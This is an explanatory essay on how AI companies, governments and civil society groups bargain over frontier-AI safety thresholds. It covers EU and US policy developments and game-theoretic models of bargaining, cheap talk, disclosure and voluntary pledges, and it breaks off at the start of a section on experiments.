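# How developers, regulators and civil society negotiate AI safety thresholds

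## Who bargains over AI safety thresholds, and over what

An AI safety threshold is a point at which a developer of advanced AI must add safeguards, stop, or answer to a regulator. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power have long set similar limits on how likely a fatal failure may be. In AI, the debate mostly concerns "frontier" systems, the general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Most of the thresholds now in use came out of bargaining among companies, governments and civil society groups, some of it in parliaments and some in meetings whose results the public has not seen.

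### The kinds of threshold

The crudest line is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a model falls under a rule. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). Under the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than that is presumed to pose "systemic risk" unless other evidence shows otherwise. The provider must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A company can count these operations and forecast them before training begins, which it cannot do with the danger a model poses.

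A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model requires specified safeguards. Developers set these thresholds in safety frameworks, which also state what the company will do when a model reaches them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. For biological and chemical risks, a model reaches High when it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Under its own rules, OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. At Critical, it also needs them during development, and it must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate ones.

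A risk threshold states how much expected harm is too much, combining likelihood and severity. AI has no settled example, but other fields do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the US aviation rule that failures preventing continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. AI texts tend to give a severity without a probability, as OpenAI and two US state laws do. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the bar for catastrophe far lower, at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 16%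 for setting a risk tolerance, partly because the company had not stated the maximum risk it would accept.

A red line forbids a use or behaviour outright, whatever the safeguards. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added one to the EU's AI Act in July 2026, banning the marketing of AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material without being intended to, but only if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards, so this part works more like a threshold than a red line.

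Koessler and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, rank compute, capability and risk in that order, with each closer to harm than the last and harder to measure. They would use compute to select models for closer scrutiny, capability as the usual trigger for safeguards, and risk to justify where that trigger is set. Analysts would start with a stated limit on risk, model how a capability could lead to harm, and set the capability threshold at the level where estimated harm would exceed the limit. They would also specify safeguards to bring the estimate back down.

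Anterola and colleagues show what the middle of that procedure involves. For each type of attack, expected yearly harm is

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from a success. The harm attributable to AI is the total over all attack types, minus the same total without AI. The arithmetic is easy and the inputs are not. For cybercrime the baseline is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the attack volumes and success rates are the researchers' own illustrative guesses. For biological weapons they found the evidence too thin to support a number at all.

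Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds but not determine them automatically. A company might estimate that a capability exceeds its risk limit and still leave the capability threshold unchanged because it distrusts the estimate or values the benefits. They also warn that a hard limit tempts companies to produce low estimates. This discretion is reasonable, but it leaves the parties to negotiate who decides which considerations outweigh the estimate, and which ones do.

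### What the parties negotiate

Every threshold involves four decisions: where to set it, who sets it, who measures whether a model has crossed it, and what happens if one has. A party can compromise on one of these and hold firm on the rest.

The EU's compute threshold for "systemic" AI models is still in dispute. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany were pushing to raise it to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for companies to rebut the classification. By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months, but the European Commission, which can amend it, had not committed to doing so, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold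 a looming test*. Part of the disagreement, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), is that some parties would rather tolerate needless scrutiny of safe systems, while others would rather let some dangerous ones through.

The wording of a threshold can affect which models cross it as much as a number can. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on added expected harm "at severe scale", while OpenAI's High level depends on what the model can do, so a model can cross OpenAI's threshold but not DeepMind's. The baseline also matters. OpenAI measures how much a model helps with biological threats against a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who compare a new model with their own last one or with a competitor's. Total risk can then climb steadily while each release appears to add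 little.

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set risk thresholds. Under the Seoul commitments of May 2024, however, each company sets its own, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found that nobody had yet published a single authoritative set.

OpenAI wrote the threshold, took the measurement and chose the response for its Astra model. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached Critical in cybersecurity. It paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Four weeks later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach Critical, with strengthened protections.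 OpenAI promised testing by government agencies and selected safety organisations, but its framework leaves the decision to the company's leadership, which an internal group advises and a board committee oversees.

Thresholds are also hard to compare by number alone because crossing them has different consequences. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations and asked developers above it mainly to notify the government and report on security and test results. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and carries heavier duties.

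### The parties and their means of pressure

Developers control the models and know the most about them. They decide whether to let outsiders test a model and whether to join an agreement. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) bases its advice to policymakers on the assumptions that developers are best placed to devise safety practices, that their incentives diverge from the public interest, and that regulators lack expertise and information. But governments also have information that developers lack. Koessler and colleagues point out that governments hold intelligence on malicious actors and on society's weak points, which companies need for any honest estimate of risk.

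A developer's voluntary disclosures can prompt a government to act. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was limiting the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. The news alarmed federal officials, and on 2 June President Trump signed an order seeking voluntary review of new models before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

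Governments make laws and control access to markets. They can use these powers to change a developer's outside option, which is what it gets if the talks fail. A company has reason to settle early if failed talks are likely to lead to a binding rule, a pressure that economists of regulation call a legislative threat. The June order did little to strengthen this threat, since its voluntary testing provisions expressly gave no authority for mandatory licensing. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the accord leading developers signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 was also voluntary, though it left room for later laws. Governments can also learn about models by cooperating with developers. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft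 and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

Civil society groups, which control neither models nor laws, bargain with publicity, expertise, legitimacy and the ability to withhold their endorsement. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign for an international agreement on prohibitions, lists more than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations as supporters, including 15 Nobel and Turing laureates. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) contribute more technical expertise and argue that thresholds should come out of deliberation among many parties.

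Campaigners cannot publicise a weak threshold unless they know what it is. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House met leading companies in August 2026 over a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, and planned to share the details only with companies that might take part. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

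The strongest party is the one whose refusal to agree would harm the others most, and which party that is depends on the setting. In a voluntary US scheme, it is arguably the leading developers, since there is nothing to review without them. In the EU, the legislature can act without the developers' consent, although it still needs their information to make the rules work.

### Venues and dates

The bargaining takes place in legislatures, at international summits, in White House meetings, in standards committees, during the drafting of codes of practice and, more recently, at the United Nations. Companies also revise their frameworks on their own. *From AI to 'killer robots'*, from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), records a June 2026 warning from a UN scientific panel that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Campaigners for red lines address governments directly, and *AI governance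 through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* explains their case.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Developers make voluntary safety commitments to the White House | Schuett and colleagues |
| October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with a 10²⁶ compute threshold | Koessler and colleagues |
| November 2023 | First global summit on frontier AI safety, Bletchley Park | Schuett and colleagues |
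| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its first Preparedness Framework | OpenAI |
| May 2024 | In Seoul, 16 companies, and separately 27 nations and the EU, pledge to define thresholds | Raman and colleagues |
| 1 August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force | European Parliament and Council |
| 20 January 2025 | US government rescinds Executive Order 14110 | Raman and colleagues |
| 10 July 2025 | EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI appears | European Commission |
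| 22 September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines opens | *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops the cyber category from its framework | Anterola and colleagues |
| May 2026 | US government announces testing agreements with three developers | Axios |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs order on voluntary pre-release review | Michigan Public |
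| 8 July 2026 | EU amends the AI Act and adds prohibitions | European Parliament and Council |
| 4 August 2026 | White House and companies discuss the unpublished review framework | Forlini |
| August 2026 | EU rules on general-purpose models become enforceable | Bertuzzi |
| 29 September 2026 | Developers sign the White House accord | Rugaber and colleagues |
| End of December 2026 | Date by which the Global Call wants a red-lines agreement | *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* |

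### How to tell whether a text has drifted

A text drifts when it moves toward one party's stated position between its first and final versions. To test for drift, researchers establish that position from documents that predate the final text, and then choose a baseline.

The most direct baseline is the first draft, which can be compared with the final text to see which clauses grew weaker or stronger. This comparison can overstate industry's influence, because drafters who expect to make concessions may write a first draft that is stricter than they want. It can also understate influence, which is harder to detect. If drafters foresee an objection and leave a clause out from the start, the objecting party gets what it wanted, but the drafts show no change.

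Researchers can also use each party's written demands as a baseline and count how many the final text meets. Exaggerated demands distort this count, because a company that asks for twice what it wants and gets half of its request appears to have lost, even though it got what it wanted. Overlapping demands also make it hard to tell who influenced the outcome. A higher EU compute threshold would please France and Germany and might also suit the experts who called for a revision, so a match between demand and outcome cannot show whose argument prevailed.

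The remaining baseline is what leading companies already did. A rule that requires no more than this changes little for them, and critics will suspect that the companies wrote it. But existing practice may be good, and a law that copies it binds the companies that lag behind and stops the leaders from backing out, as they sometimes do. Anthropic, for example, dropped its cyber category. Companies also don't develop their practices independently. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that its reporting parallels Anthropic's and that Meta influenced its criteria for choosing which risks to track.

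A hypothetical case shows how much the assessment of a negotiation can depend on the baseline. Suppose a first draft requires outside testing of every model, industry asks for no such requirement, and the leading companies already submit their most capable models for testing. The final text requires outside testing of only the most capable models. That is closer to industry's position than the first draft was, but it is still not what industry asked for. Compared with existing practice, it changes nothing for the leading companies but adds a new duty for competitors that had not been submitting their models.

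A rule's effect can also change while its text stays the same. The EU's 10²⁵ threshold dates from 2023, and it covers more models as training runs grow. A developer that asks for a higher number may therefore only be trying to keep the rule's scope from widening.

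## What formal models of bargaining and hidden information predict

Game theorists have modeled what rules parties will negotiate when each pursues its own interest and expects the others to do the same. Most of the relevant models come from environmental economics, because governments were negotiating pollution limits with industry long before anyone proposed thresholds for AI. The amount of pollution a firm chooses to abate in those models corresponds to the stringency of an AI safety threshold.

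### A worked bargain

In a simple bargaining model, a regulator and a developer negotiate the stringency of a threshold, s. At s = 0 the developer has no duties. Each further unit raises the regulator's payoff by one and lowers the developer's by one. If the talks fail, the legislature passes a rule of stringency d with probability p, and otherwise there is no rule. Failure also lowers the regulator's payoff by c_R, because it must draft a bill and find votes, and the developer's by c_D, because it must lobby and plan around an uncertain law. The regulator's outside option is therefore worth pd − c_R, and the developer's is worth −pd − c_D.

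The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to problems of this kind in 1950. He showed that a few plausible conditions, among them that the parties leave no gains unclaimed and that equally placed parties do equally well, single out one agreement. It is the one that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over failure, which here is

(s − pd + c_R) × (pd + c_D − s)

The two gains always add up to c_R + c_D, the costs that a deal saves. Two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal, so

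s − pd + c_R = pd + c_D − s

which gives

s = pd + (c_D − c_R)/2

| Case | p | d | c_R | c_D | Range both would accept | Agreed s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of a law, equal costs | 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 to 6 | 4 |
| Law unlikely, equal costs | 0.1 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 to 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Even chance of a law, regulator needs a deal | 0.5 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 0 to 5 | 2 |

When both sides would lose equally if talks failed, the agreement is as strict as the law is expected to be. In the first case, the agreement is at 4 while the regulator's bill is at 8, although the developer had no advantage in the talks. The gap arises because there was an even chance that no law would pass. In the last case, the legislative threat is just as strong, but the agreement is half as strict because the regulator has more to lose if talks fail. Its government may, for example, have promised an accord by a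 certain date.

Bargaining skill can also affect the outcome, within limits. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) gives the regulator a bargaining weight α and the firm 1 − α. In the example above, the formula becomes s = pd + αc_D − (1 − α)c_R, and a regulator with a weight of only one quarter gets 3 instead of 4 in the first case. Even a regulator that negotiates badly will not accept less than 2, because it would do better by walking away. If each side lost only 0.5 when talks failed, the possible outcomes would range from 3.5 to 4.5, and skill would hardly matter.

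A civil society group without a veto does not appear in the formula, so it can affect s only by changing p, d or one of the costs. A campaign that raises the chance of a law from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.8 to the first agreement. The group raises c_D if it can embarrass a developer that walks out or offer an endorsement conditional on a deal, and each unit increase in c_D adds 0.5 to s. Experts who help a regulator draft its bill lower c_R, and each unit decrease also adds 0.5.

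Pressure can also backfire. When campaigners demand a quick agreement, they make failure worse for the government, which lowers s. Campaigners who insist on a tougher bill may lose votes for it. If d rises from 8 to 10 but p falls from 0.5 to 0.35, the agreement falls from 4 to 3.5.

### Legislative threats

The example simplifies an idea that economists have studied since the 1990s. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a regulator and a polluter who can make a voluntary agreement while a law remains possible. When their model has a single firm, there is always some agreement that both sides prefer to waiting for the legislature. The firm generally agrees to cut pollution more when the law is more likely. If the law is likely enough, the agreement can reach the socially best level of pollution reduction, but this is not guaranteed. Their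 journal article, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), became a standard reference, and de Vries (2011), in *On Coordination of Abatement*, calls their model seminal.

When several firms face the threat of legislation, each would prefer that the others do the work of preventing it. Segerson and Miceli found that this free-riding can make a voluntary agreement less likely. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) found that free-riding need not prevent an agreement when an emissions tax threatens the whole industry, because a subgroup of firms still has reason to join and meet the target while the rest stay out. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) reports that, in a model by Manzini and Mariotti, the main result is that the firm most hostile to controls essentially determines the outcome. If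 this result carries over to AI, it should show most clearly in committees that decide by consensus.

The link between threat and effort is less smooth when industry moves first. In Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, industry chooses a level of voluntary action V, and an advocacy group then decides whether to campaign for a law. The campaign costs the group k. If it goes ahead, the regulator proposes a rule M, which passes with probability p. The group has no veto, but industry must reckon with it, because the group will campaign unless p(M − V) is k or less. To keep it out, industry must therefore offer at least

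V = M − k/p

Industry's costs rise with the square of what it does, so it makes this offer only if the offer's cost, V², is less than pM², the expected cost of doing nothing and facing the bill.

Suppose M is 0.5 and k is 0.05 in these formulas. When a bill has a 15% chance of passing, industry heads off the campaign by offering a V of 0.17. At 50%, it would have to offer 0.4, which is worse for it than risking the law, so it offers nothing. At 90%, a law is nearly certain, and industry offers 0.44. Voluntary effort can therefore fall for a time as a bill's chances improve from poor to middling.

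Lyon and Maxwell also considered an industry that does not know how much a campaign would cost the group. If the possible costs are close together, the industry may do enough to deter even a group with the lowest cost from campaigning. They offered this as a reason American companies were cutting greenhouse gases in the early 2000s, when the Bush administration had rejected mandatory limits.

A firm can also weaken the threat of legislation by acting voluntarily before it negotiates. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the firm first acts alone, then negotiates with the regulator, and faces legislation only if the negotiation fails. The regulator can make a law more likely by working for it, but this takes resources, so it works less hard if the firm has already dealt with part of the problem.

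Suppose abatement of q brings benefits of q and costs the firm q²/2, so that the best level is 1, and achieving a probability p of legislation takes the regulator p²/2 in effort. If the firm has done nothing, the regulator will raise the probability to 0.5, and a regulator with all the bargaining power can then get the firm to agree to abate 0.71. If the firm has already abated 0.2, the regulator will raise the probability only to 0.32 and can get at most 0.59 in total, so the firm abates less overall by starting early.

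A safety framework that a developer publishes before any law is proposed could work in the same way, although companies may have other reasons to publish one. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, though, the firm acts early only when it faces a regulator with enough bargaining power. If the only alternative is a law, with no option of a negotiated agreement, early action makes society better off. If the regulator can influence the law's content but not its chance of passing, early action has no effect on welfare.

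In Glachant's 2004 model, the polluter lobbies legislators, who weigh public welfare against its campaign contributions. With the same benefits and costs as before, legislators who put a weight of 0.6 on welfare and 0.4 on contributions pass an abatement quota of 0.6 instead of 1. The polluter would pay for both abatement and contributions, so it would accept a binding agreement as strict as 0.77 to avoid the legislative process. Lobbying weakens the law, but it can lead to an agreement stricter than that law.

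That advantage depends on enforcement, and most voluntary agreements are not legally binding. The regulator can punish a breach only by going back to the legislature later, so a firm that cares little about later costs can sign in order to delay. If the polluter in this example gives future costs half the weight of present ones, it will honour nothing stricter than 0.55, which is weaker than the quota. Glachant's papers differ on when non-binding agreements beat legislation. The 2004 paper favours them in two opposite cases, when lobbying has little effect and the polluter is patient, and when lobbying has a large effect and the polluter is impatient. *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements* favours them when lobbying is very effective and both sides are patient. The result changes so much between versions that it is a weak basis for advice on AI pledges. Patience is decisive in both versions,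 though, and a company racing to release its next model may have little patience.

### What a developer can credibly report

So far we have assumed that each party knows the other's position. But a developer has reason to mislead the regulator. If it would lose 2 from failed talks but persuades the regulator that it would lose only 1, the first agreement falls from 4 to 3.5. The developer also knows things about its AI models that affect where the threshold should be.

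Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much an informed party can convey through statements nobody can check, which economists call cheap talk. Applied to safety thresholds, the standard version of their model treats the right threshold as a number θ between 0 (strictest) and 1 (laxest). The developer knows θ. The regulator knows only that every value is equally likely. The developer sends a message, and the regulator then sets the threshold at a. The regulator's loss is (a − θ)² and the developer's is (a − θ − b)², where the bias b is how much laxer the developer wants the threshold to be than the regulator does.

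Because of this difference, b, the developer cannot credibly report an exact number. If the regulator believed whatever number it heard, the developer would add b to the truth. If the regulator expected this and subtracted b, the developer would add more, and the number would become uninformative. Broad grades can still be credible, because a developer that exaggerates must jump to the next grade, which may overshoot what it wants.

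With two grades, the regulator responds to "strict" by setting the threshold in the middle of the lower interval and to "lax" by setting it in the middle of the upper one. A developer whose θ lies exactly on the boundary x must be indifferent between the two, which puts the boundary at x = 1/2 − 2b. Applied to more grades, the same condition makes each grade 4b wider than the one below it. For N grades to fit between 0 and 1 with some width left for the narrowest, the bias must satisfy

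2N(N − 1)b < 1

At b = 0.05 this allows three grades, since 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 is 0.6 and a fourth grade would bring the total to 1.2. The grades run from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47 and from 0.47 to 1. Claims that a strict threshold is necessary are the most precise, because they go against the developer's interest. The three grades still cut the regulator's average squared error by about four-fifths. At b = 0.25 two grades no longer fit, so a message gives the regulator no more information than silence would. Messages are also uninformative whenever the two parties' interests are directly opposed, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* notes.

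The formula gives only an upper limit, because another possible outcome is always that the regulator ignores every message and the developer has no reason to send a meaningful one. OpenAI's High and Critical levels divide AI models into three grades. This fits the formal model, but so would almost any practical scheme, because coarse grades are easier to administer. The bias probably also varies by subject. Developers and regulators both want to prevent an engineered pandemic, but they may disagree more about safeguards that delay a release by months.

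Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017), in *Straight Talk*, later found that longer conversations improve on a single message for biases between 1/8 and about 0.35. This range includes 0.25, where a single message conveys nothing, so repeated rounds of consultation may work better than one submission.

A regulator that runs its own tests may learn less from what the developer tells it. In *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, Moreno de Barreda (2010) gave the decision-maker an unbiased but imperfect signal and found that this can make the expert's message less informative. Government testing could therefore add less to the regulator's overall knowledge than the test results alone provide.

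In *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, Pei (2015) studied a sender who must pay for information before passing it on. The sender passes on everything it learns, because it has no reason to pay for detail it would later leave out. If the same holds for AI developers, the tests they never run would deserve more attention than the results they withhold.

### Evidence that outsiders can check

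The prediction changes if the developer can stay silent but cannot lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this approach to work by Grossman and by Milgrom, both in 1981. Suppose a standard test scores a model from 0 (harmless) to 100 (dangerous), every score is equally likely, and published scores can be checked. A regulator that hears nothing might assume the average, 50, so developers with scores below 50 would publish. Silence would then imply a score between 50 and 100, with an average of 75, so developers with scores between 50 and 75 would publish too. This continues until only developers with the worst score stay silent, and the regulator learns every score without forcing anyone to disclose.

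This unravelling depends on the regulator knowing that the developer has a result to disclose. If there is an even chance that the developer never ran the test, the regulator cannot tell whether silence hides a bad result. Developers then publish scores below about 59 and withhold higher ones, and the regulator treats any developer that publishes nothing as if it had scored about 59. The most dangerous 41% of results stay hidden. A duty to run the test would restore full disclosure, even without a duty to publish.

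Disclosure can fail for other reasons. Publishing a detailed result on biological weapons may help an attacker, so a developer with nothing to hide also has a reason to stay silent. The regulator must also be able to treat silence as a bad sign, which is hard to do if it has no power to delay a release. Finally, the argument assumes that developers always want to look less dangerous. A company may want regulators to think its model is harmless but investors and customers to think it is powerful, and the same test result can be evidence of both.

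Reports about AI models usually fall between cheap talk and proof. Outsiders can repeat some tests, but their access to models is often limited, and misreporting could damage a developer's reputation and perhaps lead to a fine. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models this middle ground, where the sender can lie but is penalised for it. Risk estimates are close to cheap talk because they depend so heavily on judgement. Koessler and colleagues warn that hard limits will produce low estimates, as the Crawford–Sobel model would predict. A regulator that anticipates this will discount all estimates, including honest ones.

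### Safety floors for developers and downstream firms

The models above borrow their structure from pollution or from general theory. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, built one for AI, in which one company develops a general-purpose model and another adapts it for a particular use. The game runs in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the downstream firm or both.
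2. The two companies agree how to share the revenue.
3. The developer brings the model to some level of safety, at a cost that rises with the square of that level.
4. The downstream firm sees the result and adds safety of its own, at a cost that rises with the square of what it adds.
5. The product earns revenue, which in the simplest version is proportional to its final safety. If either company has walked away, both get nothing.

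Suppose a developer and a downstream firm split revenue equally, and all the cost and revenue parameters equal 1. Without regulation, each company contributes 0.25 to safety, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875. If the regulator then requires only the downstream firm to reach 0.49, the developer can cut its own contribution to zero. The downstream firm must then supply all the safety itself, which leaves it a profit of 0.0049, just enough to keep it from withdrawing. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the product's safety falls to 0.49. When Laufer and colleagues let the companies choose the split that maximises their joint profit, safety also falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

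A loss of 0.01 is trivial, but the same formulas allow larger losses. With an equal split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to the floor, so a badly set rule can eliminate up to a quarter of the safety that the companies would have provided without it. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing, and a floor above 0.5 cannot reduce safety below the unregulated level as long as both companies stay in business. Laufer and colleagues prove that some harmful range exists whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, and their calculations suggest that it widens as the developer's share grows. The harmful "weak" rule is therefore one that is set slightly below the safety level the market already delivers and binds only the downstream firm.

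Floors on both companies have the opposite effect. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than it did without any rule. Both would have liked to promise this much beforehand, but the developer knows the downstream firm would gain by doing less once the developer had paid for its part. A rule makes the promise believable. On this account, a developer that asks for regulation may be trying to bind its business partners, so its request is poor evidence that it has captured the regulator.

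Laufer and colleagues then added performance as a second quality companies can invest in, and solved 49,686 versions of the game on a computer. They found both harmful and mutually beneficial rules under each of three methods of dividing the revenue. The harmful rules again required slightly less safety than the unregulated level and applied mainly to the downstream firm.

The model's most questionable assumption is that safer products earn more. Customers will pay for a chatbot that does not insult them, but they have little reason to pay for a lower chance that a stranger uses the chatbot to make a weapon. A developer that earns nothing from that kind of safety invests nothing in it, so a weak rule cannot cause it to invest less. The model also takes the regulator's choice as given and assumes perfect enforcement. It is relevant to where a threshold should apply, but does not address who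 wins the argument over its level.

### Pledges backed by sanctions

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled a race between developers who can promise each other to be careful. In each round a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money and time, or skips them and moves v times as fast. The two share a small benefit each round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A developer that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster that wipes out its winnings. The probability of that disaster, r, decides what kind of race it is:

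- If r is above 1 − 1/(3v), precautions are best for the developers as a group, and they take them without any pressure.
- If r is between 1 − 1/v and 1 − 1/(3v), the group would do better with precautions, but individual developers skip them.
- If r is below 1 − 1/v, skipping precautions is best for the group as well.

In most of the calculations, a careless developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a careful one, which puts the boundaries at 33% and 78%.

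Before the race, each of two developers can offer to commit to precautions, and the commitment holds only if both agree. A developer that signs and then breaks the commitment can be slowed down as punishment, either by the other signatory, which also hurts the punisher, or by an outside institution. Nobody punishes a developer that refused to sign. Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more and occasionally try another at random, and measured how much of the time each strategy prevailed.

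When the risk was low, developers who refused to sign the pledge and skipped precautions dominated. In the lower part of the middle range, developers did best if they signed, kept their word and punished signatories who broke theirs. At higher risks, developers took precautions without signing. The pledge works in the middle range because signatories take precautions only with other signatories. A developer that refuses to sign therefore faces a rival that also skips precautions, and both do worse than two developers who keep the pledge. When punishing slowed the punisher as much as the offender, some developers signed and cheated.

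Han and colleagues compared voluntary pledges with a system that punishes every developer who skips precautions, whether or not it has promised anything. When punishment was effective and took few resources, that system also suppressed risk-taking when the risk was low, which they call over-regulation. They argue that voluntary pledges avoid this problem because a regulator need not know in advance how risky the technology is.

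This conclusion depends heavily on whose losses count. The model includes only the developers' own gains and losses, so with the numbers used, a disaster risk of up to one in three is acceptable for the group. If a disaster also harms outsiders by h times the value of the prize, the risk below which skipping precautions is worthwhile becomes (1 − 1/v)/(1 + h). With outside harm ten times the prize, this threshold falls from 33% to 3%. Letting developers refuse the pledge then allows much risk-taking that the public would want to stop.

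For the pledge to hold, signatories must also be able to tell when another has broken it and to slow the offender down. If they lack either ability, the model gives no reason to expect that an accord like the one developers signed at the White House in September 2026 will last.

### Testable predictions and the limits of the models

Between them, these models make claims that evidence could contradict, including evidence from experiments with people and with AI agents:

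- **Threat.** Agreed thresholds should weaken when a binding law becomes less likely, even if the models are as dangerous as before. Industry's unilateral efforts may follow a less regular path and fall away when the law's chances are middling.
- **Need for a deal.** With the chance of a law held constant, the party that loses more from failed talks should concede more. A public deadline that only the government cares about should lead to a laxer text.
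- **Groups without a veto.** Giving a civil society group a seat should change little unless it also affects the chance of a law, its content or the cost of failure.
- **Reporting.** Developers should report in fewer and broader grades when their interests are further from the regulator's and nobody can check the reports. A duty to run specified tests should bring out bad results that a right to publish does not.
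- **Placement.** When a new rule binds only downstream firms and asks for slightly less than they already deliver, developers should cut their own spending on safety.
- **Sanctions.** Pledges whose signatories can detect and punish a breach should outlast pledges without such provisions.

None of the models can be used to determine how strict a threshold ought to be. The Nash formula divides the gains among the negotiating parties and includes the public's losses only as far as the regulator cares about them. Most of the models also reduce the bargain to one number. But negotiators can trade a lower threshold for weaker enforcement, or accept outside testing in return for the right to choose the testers. Anyone who measures stringency without accounting for such trades will misjudge who gained.

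A researcher also cannot infer the parties' bargaining power from the agreement alone. In the worked example, an agreed stringency of 2 can result when the regulator needs a deal and a law has an even chance of passing, or when the regulator and developer have equal costs and a law has only a one-in-four chance. The final text would be identical whether the cause was the regulator's weak bargaining position or the lack of votes for a law. To distinguish these cases, a researcher needs separate evidence of what each party expected to happen if the talks failed.

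## Experiments and simulations of threshold bargaining

The formal models assume that people weigh threats and costs much as an economist would. Laboratory experiments can test this assumption, but most of the relevant ones come from research on climate change. None of those has a player in the role of developer or regulator, so their results apply to AI only by analogy.

They also use "threshold" differently, to mean a danger point that the experimenter or a random draw sets. The players decide only how much to pay to avoid it.

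### The collective-risk game

Many of these experiments build on a game that the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the original rules. Six players start with €40 each, and in each of ten rounds every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common pot. If the pot reaches €120, the players keep whatever they have left and the pot pays for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it falls short, they have a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing their remaining money, depending on the version. About half of the groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, but most failed at the lower risks.

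Some of those failures made financial sense. An equal share of the target is €20, which leaves each player with €20. If nobody pays anything, each player expects to keep €40 × (1 − p), where p is the probability of loss, so paying is worthwhile for the group only when p is above one half. At 10%, the players do better by taking the risk. At 90%, they expect to keep only €4 each if nobody pays, so they do much better by meeting the target. Groups can still fail at 90% because no player can reach €120 alone, and money paid into a pot that falls short is wasted.

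AI developers face a similar temptation to let others pay for precautions. But the game has no regulator, every player has the same information, and nobody can lose more than €40. Only the players, who decide how much to contribute, suffer if they contribute too little. Their contributions are added together, so one player's large contribution can make up for another's small one. AI safeguards often can't make up for each other in this way. If one company releases a model that helps people make a biological weapon, its competitors' caution does not cancel the harm.

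### When nobody knows where the danger begins

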